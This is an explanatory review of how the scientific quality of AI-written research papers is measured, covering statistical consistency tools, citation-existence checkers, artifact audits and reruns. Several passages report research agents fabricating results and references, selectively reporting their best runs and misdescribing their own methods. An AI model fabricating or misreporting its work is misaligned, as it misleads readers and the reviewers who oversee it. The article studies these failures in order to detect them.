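# Measuring the scientific quality of machine-written research manuscripts: automatic checks, expert audit and independent reruns

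## What is being measured, and what each kind of check needs

A machine-written manuscript is a research paper whose text, and usually whose experiments, come from an AI system with little or no human editing. Measuring its scientific quality means finding out whether its claims hold, whether they are new and whether they matter. Volume makes this a problem in its own right. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the system The AI Scientist, said that one of its papers costs around $140 and takes 15 hours to produce. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automated system that produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each, one every two and a half hours. Experts cannot review papers at that rate, so programs will have to do part of the judging. Which part they can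 do depends on the property being judged.

### From topic to paper

The systems differ in design but follow much the same steps. A person supplies a topic, sometimes in a sentence or two, and the system searches the literature, writes down candidate questions and discards the weak ones. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which queries a database of papers and drops any idea too close to published work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a simpler and more recent design, in which an ordinary coding agent (running gpt-6.1-sol) follows written instructions. The agent must write at least twelve questions, test each for known faults, such as a result that would follow from the definitions alone, and get one critique from a different model before it chooses.

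Next, the agent makes a plan, which in FARS is a machine-readable list that puts the baselines (existing methods used for comparison) before the main experiments, and the main experiments before any further analysis. The agent then writes code, runs it, reads the error messages, fixes the code and runs it again. The later version of The AI Scientist does this as a tree search, trying several scripts in parallel and branching from the promising ones. Such a system may have run far more experiments than its paper mentions, and someone who reads only the paper sees only the ones that were selected.

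The system writes the paper last, filling in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots and looking up references as it goes. Before drafting, FARS also makes a "blueprint" that ties each central claim to the experiments, files and literature behind it.

The artifacts of a run are everything it leaves besides the paper, including code, configuration files, logs, raw outputs and data. For every experiment in its tree, The AI Scientist stores the script, the written plan, any error trace, the running time, the metrics, the plots and a model's critique of them. Fujimura also requires the agent to commit its plans before it runs the experiments that use them, and allows it to add to its records but not rewrite them. The records include a timeline, each claim with its evidence and a note on whether the claim is exploratory, each call to an outside model with the reply and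 the cost, and a list of file hashes (fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file). One script regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model.

Outsiders often get much less than this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined the public record of 24 runnable research systems and found code for 83% of them. Only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

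### Why good prose stopped counting

Readers used to be able to infer something about research from how well it was written up. Describing a method exactly takes time and a command of the subject, so polished writing was loosely correlated with careful work. A language model can write equally polished prose whether or not the experiment worked.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this break in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a detector to pick out abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and scored how complex the writing was (long sentences, long words). Their stand-in for quality was whether a preprint from 2023 or later had reached a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with better odds of publication among papers without signs of model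 assistance, but with worse odds among assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern.

The result is a correlation, it relies on a detector that reads only abstracts, and it concerns people who used the models of 2023 and early 2024 as writing aids. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), an analysis of ICLR submissions, also differs somewhat on the starting point. It found that easier prose had a slight advantage before 2024, and that a somewhat difficult, professional tone did better in 2024 and 2025, provided the sentences stayed short. That analysis compares years and does not separate assisted papers from the rest, so both findings can be right. Either way, a quantity is not a useful measure of quality if its relation to quality changes sign between groups of papers.

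Marking a paper down because a machine seems to have written it is also a poorly supported shortcut. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) concludes from 69,209 health-informatics articles that model-assisted writing is not simply a marker of weaker scholarship.

Readers have lost a second source of trust. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, points out that people accept a colleague's account of an experiment partly because they can question the colleague, and because a colleague who makes things up may lose a reputation or a job. An agent has no reputation or job to lose, and its account of its work may be inaccurate. A human can still sign the paper and take the blame, as Mo wants, but a signatory who did not do the work cannot answer detailed questions about it. To replace this source of trust, Mo proposes that the tools automatically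 record the work as it proceeds, which means readers would again rely on artifacts.

### The property and the instrument

"Quality" is too coarse a word to test. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) splits it into five properties:

- Novelty: whether the work goes beyond recombining nearby literature.
- Validity: whether the whole chain from question through method and execution to conclusion is warranted.
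- Impact: whether the work matters to anyone beyond the completed task.
- Reliability: whether the outcome is stable under repetition, with other random seeds or slightly different tools.
- Provenance: whether a later reader can trace a claim back to the log line, code or source it rests on.

The survey distinguishes these properties from the instruments that supply evidence about them: benchmarks, expert review, reruns, artifact tracing and long-term follow-up. A benchmark score is such evidence, and so is acceptance at a peer-reviewed workshop, which The AI Scientist's developers obtained for one paper. The typical mistake, which the survey calls "authority borrowing", is to treat a good result on one property as evidence of the others.

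An astrophysics pipeline shows that a number can be traceable to its source and still be biased. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, built a system that rejects any number in a report unless the number appears in a recorded output of a vetted tool or in the original request, or the report gives its location in a cited paper. Zhou then had it re-measure the polarization of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. All 14 quantities agreed with the published ones within three standard deviations, but all ten that concerned the degree of polarization came out low. The pipeline reported the offset without finding its cause, which related work traced to the way the analysis weighted individual events. The provenance rule checks only where a number comes from, so detecting the bias required a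 comparison with outside results.

Reruns have a similar limitation, because they can reproduce a result without revealing that it was misinterpreted. In Fujimura's five evaluation runs, a reviewing agent on a different model family (Claude Opus 5.5) recomputed the results in every first draft from its records. The numbers matched, but the agent still found problems of interpretation that required corrections to the conclusions.

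Validity is the hardest of the five to use as it stands, because it covers bugs, unfair comparisons, bad statistics and overstated conclusions, and no single method detects all of these. Measuring it requires dividing it further, and a practical way to do so is by the materials a checker would need.

### What a check needs to see

An automatic check is a test that a program runs on every paper without a human decision. The program may include a language model. In an expert audit, a qualified person examines a paper, or a sample of its claims, against sources or artifacts. Both depend on the available evidence, and some kinds of evidence cost much more than others.

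| Evidence needed | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The manuscript alone | Whether the text agrees with its own tables, and whether the sums add up | Whether any experiment produced the numbers |
| Outside records, such as bibliographic databases and the cited works | Whether a reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it; whether an earlier paper has the same idea | Anything missing from the records |
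| Artifacts | Whether a reported number occurs in the logs; whether the code carries out the described method; which runs the system left out | Whether the code would give that number again |
| A new run | Whether the result comes back | Whether the experiment was a fair test of the claim |
| Human judgement | Whether the comparison was reasonable and the finding worth having | Whether another expert would agree |

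The rows are ordered roughly by the resources each check needs, from least to most. The order isn't strict, because an expert may draw on any of the other four kinds of evidence and usually should. Evidence from artifacts should be kept separate from evidence from a new run. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing agent-written papers against their repositories, treats reading the code and executing it as separate steps that yield separate evidence. A new run can be a rerun, in which someone else executes the paper's own code on its own data, or a replication, which is stronger because it tests the claim with new code, data or subjects. A replication can therefore expose a mistake that the original code would repeat.

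In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and code help a language model detect methodological faults in research projects. They took projects from two research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, and assembled 200 cases for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each case twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added. From the paper alone, it flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, barely better than chance. With logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. The fault it most often missed from the paper was selective reporting, where a system tries several variants and writes up the one with the best test score. It caught 32% of those cases from the paper and 67% with the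 full record, since the evidence for selective reporting is in the runs that the paper omits. The model is old by now, and a current one would probably do better with either set of documents, but it still could not find a discarded run in a paper that does not mention it.

Checking a single sentence in a machine-written manuscript, such as "Our method beats X by 5%, extending Smith 2024," can require all five kinds of evidence.

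A bibliographic database can confirm that "Smith 2024" exists. Checking "extending" means reading Smith's text to see whether Smith did the thing that the new paper builds on. The word also implies novelty, which can only be checked by searching the literature and judging similarity, because someone else may have published the same extension. "5%" can be wrong within the manuscript itself: if the results table has 80 for X and 84 for the new method, the gain is 5% in relative terms and 4 percentage points, and a program can test whether the text uses one of these consistently. The logs are needed to check whether an experiment produced the 84. "Our method" implies that the code does what the methods section describes, and checking that requires reading the code. "Beats" needs a new run, preferably several with different seeds, since a gap of that size may be noise. If X is an outdated baseline,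 or the system tuned its own method for hours and ran X with default settings, the sentence can pass all these checks and still mislead, so someone who knows the field also needs to review the comparison.

Judging a whole sentence as "supported" or "unsupported" loses most of the information, because the reference may be real and the number traceable even when the comparison is worthless.

### How often a check is wrong

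For each property, two questions decide how much of the work can go to a program. Can a program compute the answer at all? And how often is the computed answer wrong? The second takes three figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the check flags.
- Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real faults.

Zhou's experiment shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The pipeline writes its own analysis tools, and each new tool has to pass a set of automatic checks and then a code review by a language model from a different provider than the model that wrote it. Zhou planted 65 defects. The automatic checks stopped 18, a sensitivity of 28%, and the reviewing model stopped 46 of the remaining 47. But the reviewing model also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, a specificity of 42%. A reviewer that rejects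 nearly everything will miss few defects, and this is as true for papers as for the code tested here.

Precision depends on how common faults are as well as on the check. In Zhou's mix of 47 faulty and 69 correct changes, 46 of the reviewer's 86 rejections were right, a little over half. If only 50 in 1,000 changes were faulty, the same reviewer would reject about 49 of the faulty changes and about 550 of the 950 correct ones, and its precision would fall to 8%. Tests on a balanced set, half faulty and half sound, like the one Luo and colleagues used, therefore overstate the precision of any check meant for papers in which the fault is rare.

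All three figures also require an answer key. Planting faults provides one, but planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The key is easy to get for missing references, but for novelty it depends on specialists' opinions, and for impact it may not exist for years. Agreement between two models is no substitute for an answer key. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, argue that a checker from the same model family as the writer is liable to share its errors, so the two may agree and both be wrong. They classified 15 of 21 research systems as relying on internal evaluators of this kind for validation. Zhou and Fujimura both use another company's model, which lowers that risk, but none of these studies measured by how much.

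False flags from automated checks create work for people. Mo proposes three tiers of scrutiny: automated checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and of whatever the checks flag, and full review of high-stakes claims. Under this arrangement a person must inspect every flag, so at a precision of 8% they read about twelve flags for each real fault.

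## What a program can check from the manuscript alone

A program can check some properties of a manuscript with almost no error because the files contain all the information needed. For example, it can test whether a project in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most technical papers, compiles.

| Property | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The source files are complete and free of fatal typesetting errors | Whether anything in them is true |
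| Unresolved references | Each citation and cross-reference leads to an entry, figure or section in the same project | Whether the cited work exists |
| Missing sections | The headings that the venue requires are present | Whether the text under them does its job |
| Length | The paper fits the venue's limit | Whether the content needed the space |
| Counts of figures and equations | How much visual and formal material there is | Whether the figures show measured data and the equations are correct |
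| Cost and time of the run | What another such paper would cost, and how much computation the run can have included | Whether the experiments were any good |

Samsonau (2026) tested *sciwrite-lint*, a tool that checks manuscripts on the author's own computer, by planting 38 citations without a bibliography entry and 30 broken cross-references in real papers. The tool caught 67 of the 68 errors and raised no false alarms.

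Scripts can still have bugs, and a bug affects every paper that triggers it. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research system with a filter that blanks any table entry it cannot trace to a measured value. The filter misread the commas in large numbers, turning 13,365,000 into 13,---,000, and wrongly blanked 24 values in one paper before the developers fixed it.

Counts are the weakest of these measures, since a system can add equations without adding scientific content. In ResearchArena, a comparison of AI research agents, the agent whose papers had the most equations and theorems also fabricated the most.

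Cost and time come from the run's log, not the manuscript, but a script can extract them just as easily. *Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists $2.33 and about 19 minutes for a paper from Agent Laboratory, $20 to $25 per attempt for The AI Scientist v2, and $8.10 and 3.2 hours for its own system. Comparing these figures is harder because they reflect different models, topics and price lists, and a cost per attempt isn't a cost per finished paper. Run time can still help check whether a reported experiment was possible, since a 19-minute run cannot have included an experiment that takes a day.

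### Recomputing p-values

Scripts can also test whether a paper's numbers are consistent with one another. The best-known tool for this is statcheck, which psychologists developed to check significance tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. For a standard test, it can be calculated from two other reported numbers, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size). If a paper reports t(28) = 2.20, the two-sided p-value must be about 0.036, so statcheck flags a reported p of 0.01. The tool allows for rounding, since 2.20 could stand for anything from 2.195 to 2.205. It labels an inconsistency "gross" if correcting the p-value would move the result across the 0.05 significance threshold. The error in this example is not gross, because both p-values are below 0.05.

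Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 258,105 results in 16,695 articles. About half the articles had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%).

The statcheck website gives the tool's accuracy as 96.2% to 99.9%, but this covers only the results that the tool extracts. The figures come from Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2017), in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*, who compared the tool with 1,120 hand-coded results from 48 articles. Statcheck found 685 (61%) of those results. It searches only for the exact format of the American Psychological Association, and skips a result if the author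 used a semicolon instead of a comma or put an effect size before the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tried 187 short test strings and found misreadings as well as omissions. For example, the tool treated R2(12)=.3, a measure of model fit, as a chi-square test.

High accuracy is also easy to reach when most results are sound. On its default settings, statcheck raised 60 flags in the validity study, and 34 were right, a precision of 57%. With automatic detection of one-sided tests, 29 of 48 flags were right. In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) used the figures from this second setting and also counted the errors that probably lay among the results statcheck never extracted, which lowered the estimated sensitivity to 52%.

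Part of this dispute is about what counts as an error. Nuijten and colleagues also did a stricter count, which treated "p = .000" as an error (a p-value is never exactly zero), along with some results that listed the wrong degrees of freedom. By that standard, 52 of the 60 flags statcheck raised with its default settings were right, as were 47 of the 48 it raised with one-sided detection. So statcheck's precision can be defended, but the program skipped 435 results regardless of how errors are defined.

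An author who ran three tests may properly multiply each p-value by three to correct for multiple testing, but statcheck will flag the result because the p-value no longer matches the test statistic. Statcheck also doesn't detect missing corrections, as Böschen points out. This second problem matters more for machine-written manuscripts. If a system tries twenty variants and reports the best one with an uncorrected p-value, the result passes because the numbers match.

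A language model can fix most of the extraction problem. In *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, Pleunes (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find the test results and ordinary code to do the arithmetic. On 40 of the articles from the validity study, the script found 805 of 818 eligible results (98.4%), and by the strict standard 60 of its 64 flags were right. It cost about two cents per article. The comparison somewhat favors the new script, because Pleunes left out eight articles whose results were in tables missing from the web version. Neither script can check the results of a machine-learning paper that lists accuracies without a significance test, as many do.

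### Impossible averages

The GRIM test (for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") needs even less information. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, the scores must add up to a whole number. A reported mean of 3.48 is impossible because it would require a sum of 69.6. The nearest possible sums, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50.

GRIM detects fewer errors as samples grow. It can check a mean reported to two decimals only if there are fewer than 100 scores, because with more scores every two-decimal value is possible. It can check a percentage reported to one decimal for samples of up to about 1,000, so it applies to some machine-learning results. For example, an accuracy of 83.3% on 200 questions is impossible in a single run because it would require 166.6 correct answers. But if the figure is an average over three runs, 500 correct answers out of 600 round to 83.3%, so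 the checker has to know how many runs there were.

A failed test shows that something in the report is wrong, but not what the error is or how it happened. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for spotting anomalies in psychology, attributes most failures to carelessness and few to dishonesty. The error also may not affect the conclusion. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found potential GRIM inconsistencies in 7 of 11 studies, and removing those 7 studies barely changed the pooled estimates.

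GRIM is much harder to automate than statcheck, although the arithmetic is simpler. A program must establish that the underlying data are whole numbers and find the right sample size, which may be several paragraphs away. Pleunes's script used GPT-4o for this. In 30 articles with suitable data, it flagged 104 means as impossible. Only 20 of these were among the 61 that the test's inventors had marked, so it missed 41. The inventors' annotations were incomplete, so the true precision may be a little better than 19%. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the script fed it each article in pieces of 1,000 words, which often separated a mean from its sample size. A current model given the whole paper should do better.

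### The same number in two places

A broader check compares every mention of a quantity across the abstract, text and tables. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) divides this into finding the numbers that refer to the same fact and testing whether they are equal. Simple rules can test equality, but finding the matching numbers requires an understanding of context, because an 84.0 in one table and an 83.6 in another may contradict each other or may come from different datasets.

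A manuscript can contradict itself in its wording as well as its numbers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted several kinds of contradiction in manuscripts to test automated reviewers. In one, a speed-up of 2.25 times in the results became 2.5 times in the abstract. In another, a method that "performs comparably" to earlier ones became one that "consistently surpasses" them. Only a human or machine reader can catch the second kind.

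Samsonau's tool uses a small language model to look for percentages that don't add up to 100, sample sizes that change between sections, totals that don't match their parts, and abstracts that contradict the body. The near-perfect result on planted errors doesn't cover these checks, because all 68 planted errors were broken citations and cross-references.

Better evidence comes from Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, including 45 numerical errors in each field. These ranged from a second decimal that differed between the abstract and the body to percentages that added up to more than 100. The best systems caught 91% of the numerical errors in each field.

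The share of errors caught depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 13%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 58%. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 79% to 91% on astrophysics when it could write and run scripts, but only from 84% to 87% on machine learning, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that "a language model checked the numbers" unless they also know which model and procedure were used.

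Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each system on untouched copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false, except for mathematical flags, of which 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. They call this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of flags, so it reflects precision rather than specificity. Other language models judged nearly all of the flags, with a human check on only one paper.

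### Spark-to-Paper: scripts and judgement combined

Qian and colleagues tested what such checks achieve when a research system applies them to its own drafts. The system, Spark-to-Paper, was published in August 2026 and consists of thirteen instruction packages that run inside the coding assistant Claude Code. It is designed to use scripts for tasks that follow an explicit rule and leave the rest to the model.

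The scripts run between stages and check the venue template, the plan of the paper, the citations, the manuscript, the figures and the final compilation. A fatal fault stops the process. The manuscript check looks for leftover placeholders, malformed result tables and undefined notation. If the system has no measurements yet, the check rejects any experimental result in the draft, and table cells must stay empty. Once there are measurements, it flags quantities that it cannot trace to the supplied data.

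The model labels each major claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported, contradicted or in need of confirmation, based on the evidence. It records its reasons, then keeps, narrows or removes the claim. After each edit, it also runs a self-review for local inconsistencies. In an adversarial review, it criticizes the whole manuscript from different angles in several separate passes. Each objection must quote the passage it concerns, and the system drops the objection if the problem is absent, is dealt with elsewhere in the paper, or lies outside the paper's stated scope.

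To test this, Qian and colleagues put 36 unsupported claims into the source material before drafting and counted how many each configuration detected.

| Configuration | Claims detected | 95% interval | Added cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass draft, no checks | 5 of 36 (14%) | 6–29% | |
| With gates | 25 of 36 (69%) | 53–82% | $5.30 |
| With gates and self-review | 29 of 36 (81%) | 65–90% | $0.60 |
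| With gates, self-review and adversarial review | 33 of 36 (92%) | 78–97% | $1.60 |

Blinded raters assessed 60 of the issues that the adversarial review raised. They could not decide on three and judged 42 of the other 57 to be real, a precision of 74%. There is no such figure for the gates, so nobody knows how many sound claims the gates stopped.

The increase from 5 to 25 is too large to be chance. The increase from 29 to 33 is a difference of only four claims. Even if the adversarial review found four new claims and lost none, four differences in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

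The jump can't be credited to scripts alone, because the added layer also uses a model. The paper describes the layer as "deterministic and model-based gates", and adding it used 8.1 million more tokens (units of text that the model processes) per manuscript, far more than scripts alone would need. The gates also have access to the experimental data when there are any. A program with only the manuscript would probably do worse than the 92% detection rate, which was measured with both the model and this access.

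Qian and colleagues tested their own system. They took some sensible precautions by fixing the topics and criteria in advance, registering the protocol with an outside timestamp, and using the same 36 claims throughout. But they also chose the claims, which fall into ten families of failure. If the gates were built to stop those failures, the test measures how well the system handles known problems and gives little idea of how it would handle new ones.

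The 36 planted claims may also have been easier to find than natural faults, so 92% is probably an optimistic estimate. A planted claim comes from outside the project, so the rest of the project usually contradicts it or at least fails to support it. But when a model invents a result while drafting, it may write the table, discussion and abstract to match. Natural faults also occur in different places. Most of the inconsistencies in *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which peer reviewers found in real papers, are between a figure and the text or within a single figure, and a comparison of numbers in text and tables would miss them.

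### Consistent inventions

All the consistency checks above detect disagreement, so they work best on careless errors. They can miss the problem described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), where a research agent attributes real numbers to the wrong experiment, because those numbers can agree with everything else in the paper. A manuscript can also describe the wrong method without contradicting itself. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined runs of The AI Scientist v2 and found a case where the manuscript's proposed add-on to an existing model had been coded as a replacement for it.

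Invented tables sometimes differ measurably from real ones. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) compared tables from human-written papers with tables fabricated by AI and found more arithmetic coherence in the human ones, meaning that neighbouring values were more often related by a meaningful difference or percentage change, as when one column gives the improvement over another. Low coherence can justify a closer look at a paper, but it cannot prove that a table is invented, because the difference is only a statistical tendency. The difference is also easy to remove. If a system makes up the raw scores, computes every average, difference and p-value from them with a script, and copies the results correctly into the text and abstract, the paper will be fully coherent and will pass every test in this section.

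## Whether the cited works exist

A manuscript's files don't show whether the works in its bibliography exist, so a program has to look them up elsewhere. A reference is fabricated if it corresponds to no real publication. An entry with a wrong page number or a title shortened from memory is only inaccurate, because a reader can still find the work.

Identifiers can make it harder to tell an incorrect reference from a fabricated one. A DOI is a permanent code that leads to one publication. An entry that describes a real paper but carries another paper's DOI contains an error. A reference with a real DOI is still fabricated if its title and authors describe a paper that nobody wrote, and a program that only tests whether the DOI works will pass it.

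Studies also differ on when a faulty reference counts as fake. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates untraceable works from real works with wrong details. For example, it reports 16 papers at leading AI conferences that cite a real paper, AugMix, under the wrong title, possibly copied from the "cite" button on the website that hosts the paper's reviews. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) would call such a reference fake, because it requires the title, authors, venue and identifier all to match the record. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) counts even a wrong year as "hallucinated". It also has a middle class, "potential", for entries that can't be settled from the records, such as an author listed as Mike who publishes as Michael.

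### Looking a reference up

Most checking tools follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Parse the entry into title, authors, venue, year and identifiers. This is easy with the structured bibliography file of a LaTeX project and harder with a PDF, where entries run across columns and software misreads characters.
2. Follow any DOI or arXiv number (arXiv is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science) and retrieve the record it leads to.
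3. Search by title in Crossref, the registry where publishers record DOIs, in the large paper indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and in arXiv. No single database covers everything.
4. Compare the fields of the entry with those of the best match.
5. Send near misses to a language model or a person.

The comparison usually relies on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. The similarity score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string. Xu and colleagues accept a title if its similarity to a known one is above 0.9, so an 80-character title can differ by at most seven characters. In real papers, 0.4% of citations scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of citations that language models generated on request.

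A check that matches only titles will accept a real title with invented authors. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a tool that also scores how well the authors match. If the title matches well but the authors don't, the tool lowers the title score by half the difference between 100 and the author score. A perfect title match with no correct author therefore scores 50 out of 100 before further penalties, and the tool reports that a work exists only if the score is above 50.

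Li and colleagues' tool, CiteTracer, starts with the sources that take the fewest resources to query and stops when one confirms the reference. Fixed rules handle differences in capitalization and known abbreviations, and language models judge only the cases the rules don't resolve.

### Why real works fail the lookup

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first title search found no match for 4.9% of them, or more than five million. Removing entries that were unlikely to be academic works cut this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search then lowered it further. So most of the initial failures were websites, other non-academic sources and badly parsed titles.

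Databases also have gaps. Many books and older works have no DOI, and Crossref may lack preprints and regional journals. A paper may have one title and year as a preprint and another in a journal, so a checker has to accept either version. ICLR (2026) reports that the checker it used to screen submissions failed to find papers whose non-English titles the citing authors had translated into English.

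Lookups can also pass works that don't exist. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Their procedure accepted a reference if several papers cited the same title, so it could pass a fabrication that other authors had copied.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very specific check can produce mostly false alarms when few references are fabricated. Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.5% processes 100,000 references, 0.1% of them fabricated. It flags 95 of the 100 fabricated references and about 500 of the 99,900 real ones, so its precision is 16%. If 20% of the references are fabricated, the same checker flags 19,000 fabricated references and only 400 real ones, so its precision is 98%.

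Xu and colleagues' tool flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations in published conference papers, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged citations by hand. Of the cited works, 1,301 were real, 490 were non-academic sources such as websites, 136 were real works with wrong details, and 603 were untraceable. The tool's precision for fabricated references was therefore 24%, although it had wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the other citations.

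The tool's sensitivity is less certain. The researchers checked 400 citations that it had passed and found no invalid ones, but a sample of that size can't rule out that 0.75% of passed citations are invalid. At that rate, the tool would have missed about 16,000 invalid citations out of 2.2 million, many more than the 603 they found.

In the second situation, a model writes references from memory. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for computer-science references, and the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% to 95% across models. A machine-written manuscript may resemble either situation, depending on whether the system looked up its references.

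### How common fabricated references are

The best-known audit of published papers is a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, which CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes in some detail. This audit and the other main counts measured different things.

| Source | Papers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
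| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | A reference with a PubMed identifier whose title is in none of four databases | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers and preprints from four archives, 2020 to 2025 | The rise in untraceable titles above the level before ChatGPT | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025, depending on the archive |
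| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, 2020 to 2025 | An untraceable work, confirmed by hand | 603 references in 486 papers (0.86%) |
| NeurIPS 2025, as Abbonato reports | More than 4,000 accepted papers | A reference that outside investigators judged to be AI-invented | More than 100 references in at least 53 papers |
| ICLR 2026, from ICLR and Li and colleagues | 19,525 submissions | A fabricated reference that the chairs confirmed | 647 submissions rejected (3.3%) |

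Topaz and colleagues found that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. CIDRAP reports that their system had a precision of 91%. Because fabricated references are so rare, that precision implies that the system wrongly flagged only about one real reference in 250,000. It achieved this by passing flagged references through a series of filters, which may also have removed some fabricated ones. According to Practical Neurology, the validation did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed.

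The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues may have missed many fabricated references. Its figures imply that about 0.013% of the references checked in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, were fabricated at the end of 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for the same archive in August of that year, about twenty times as much. One likely reason for the difference is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, excluding the 23% without one. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so they could detect it only if the entry carried another paper's identifier. Most invented papers would probably be among the references they excluded.

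The higher figure may include more than fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues did not classify references individually, but measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its earlier, stable level. Their estimate therefore includes anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. Language models are still the most plausible main cause of the rise, because the rate was higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of model use (a correlation of 0.44).

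In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the papers with fabricated references had only one or two, although 18 of the 30 references checked in one paper were fabricated. Spot checks are therefore a poor substitute for checking the full list. If a list of 40 references contains one fabrication, a reviewer who looks up five of them has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

The highest figure for a conference comes from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software. It scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 and published 50 confirmed cases. If each case came from a different paper, that would be one in six of the scanned submissions, compared with the 3.3% that the conference eventually rejected. The 300 can't represent all submissions unless the company chose them at random.

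None of these studies determines how many of its papers were machine-written. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause of the fabrications, and list paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and deliberate misconduct as possibilities alongside careless use of AI. Xu and colleagues also decline to attribute individual cases to AI. They found an untraceable reference in a paper from a 2022 security conference, held before ChatGPT was released. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a detector's estimate that 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions had more than 50% AI content and that very few were entirely AI-written. The prevalence figures therefore describe mostly human authors, some of whom used a model, and are weak evidence of how often a fully automated system invents a reference.

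### How accurate the checking tools are

Shi et al. and Li et al. each built a benchmark by altering real references and compared their own tool with others. The table shows the share of faulty references that each checker flagged and the share of sound references that it wrongly flagged.

| Test set | Checker | Faulty flagged | Sound wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, generated faults | CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 4% |
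| | GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 72% | 17% |
| CiteAudit, references from real papers | CiteAudit's own system | 95% | 5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| | GPTZero | 72% | 47% |
| CiteTracer, generated faults, bibliography file | CiteTracer | 99.8% | 3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 97% | 6% |
| CiteTracer, generated faults, PDF | CiteTracer | 99.8% | 7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 90% | 5% |

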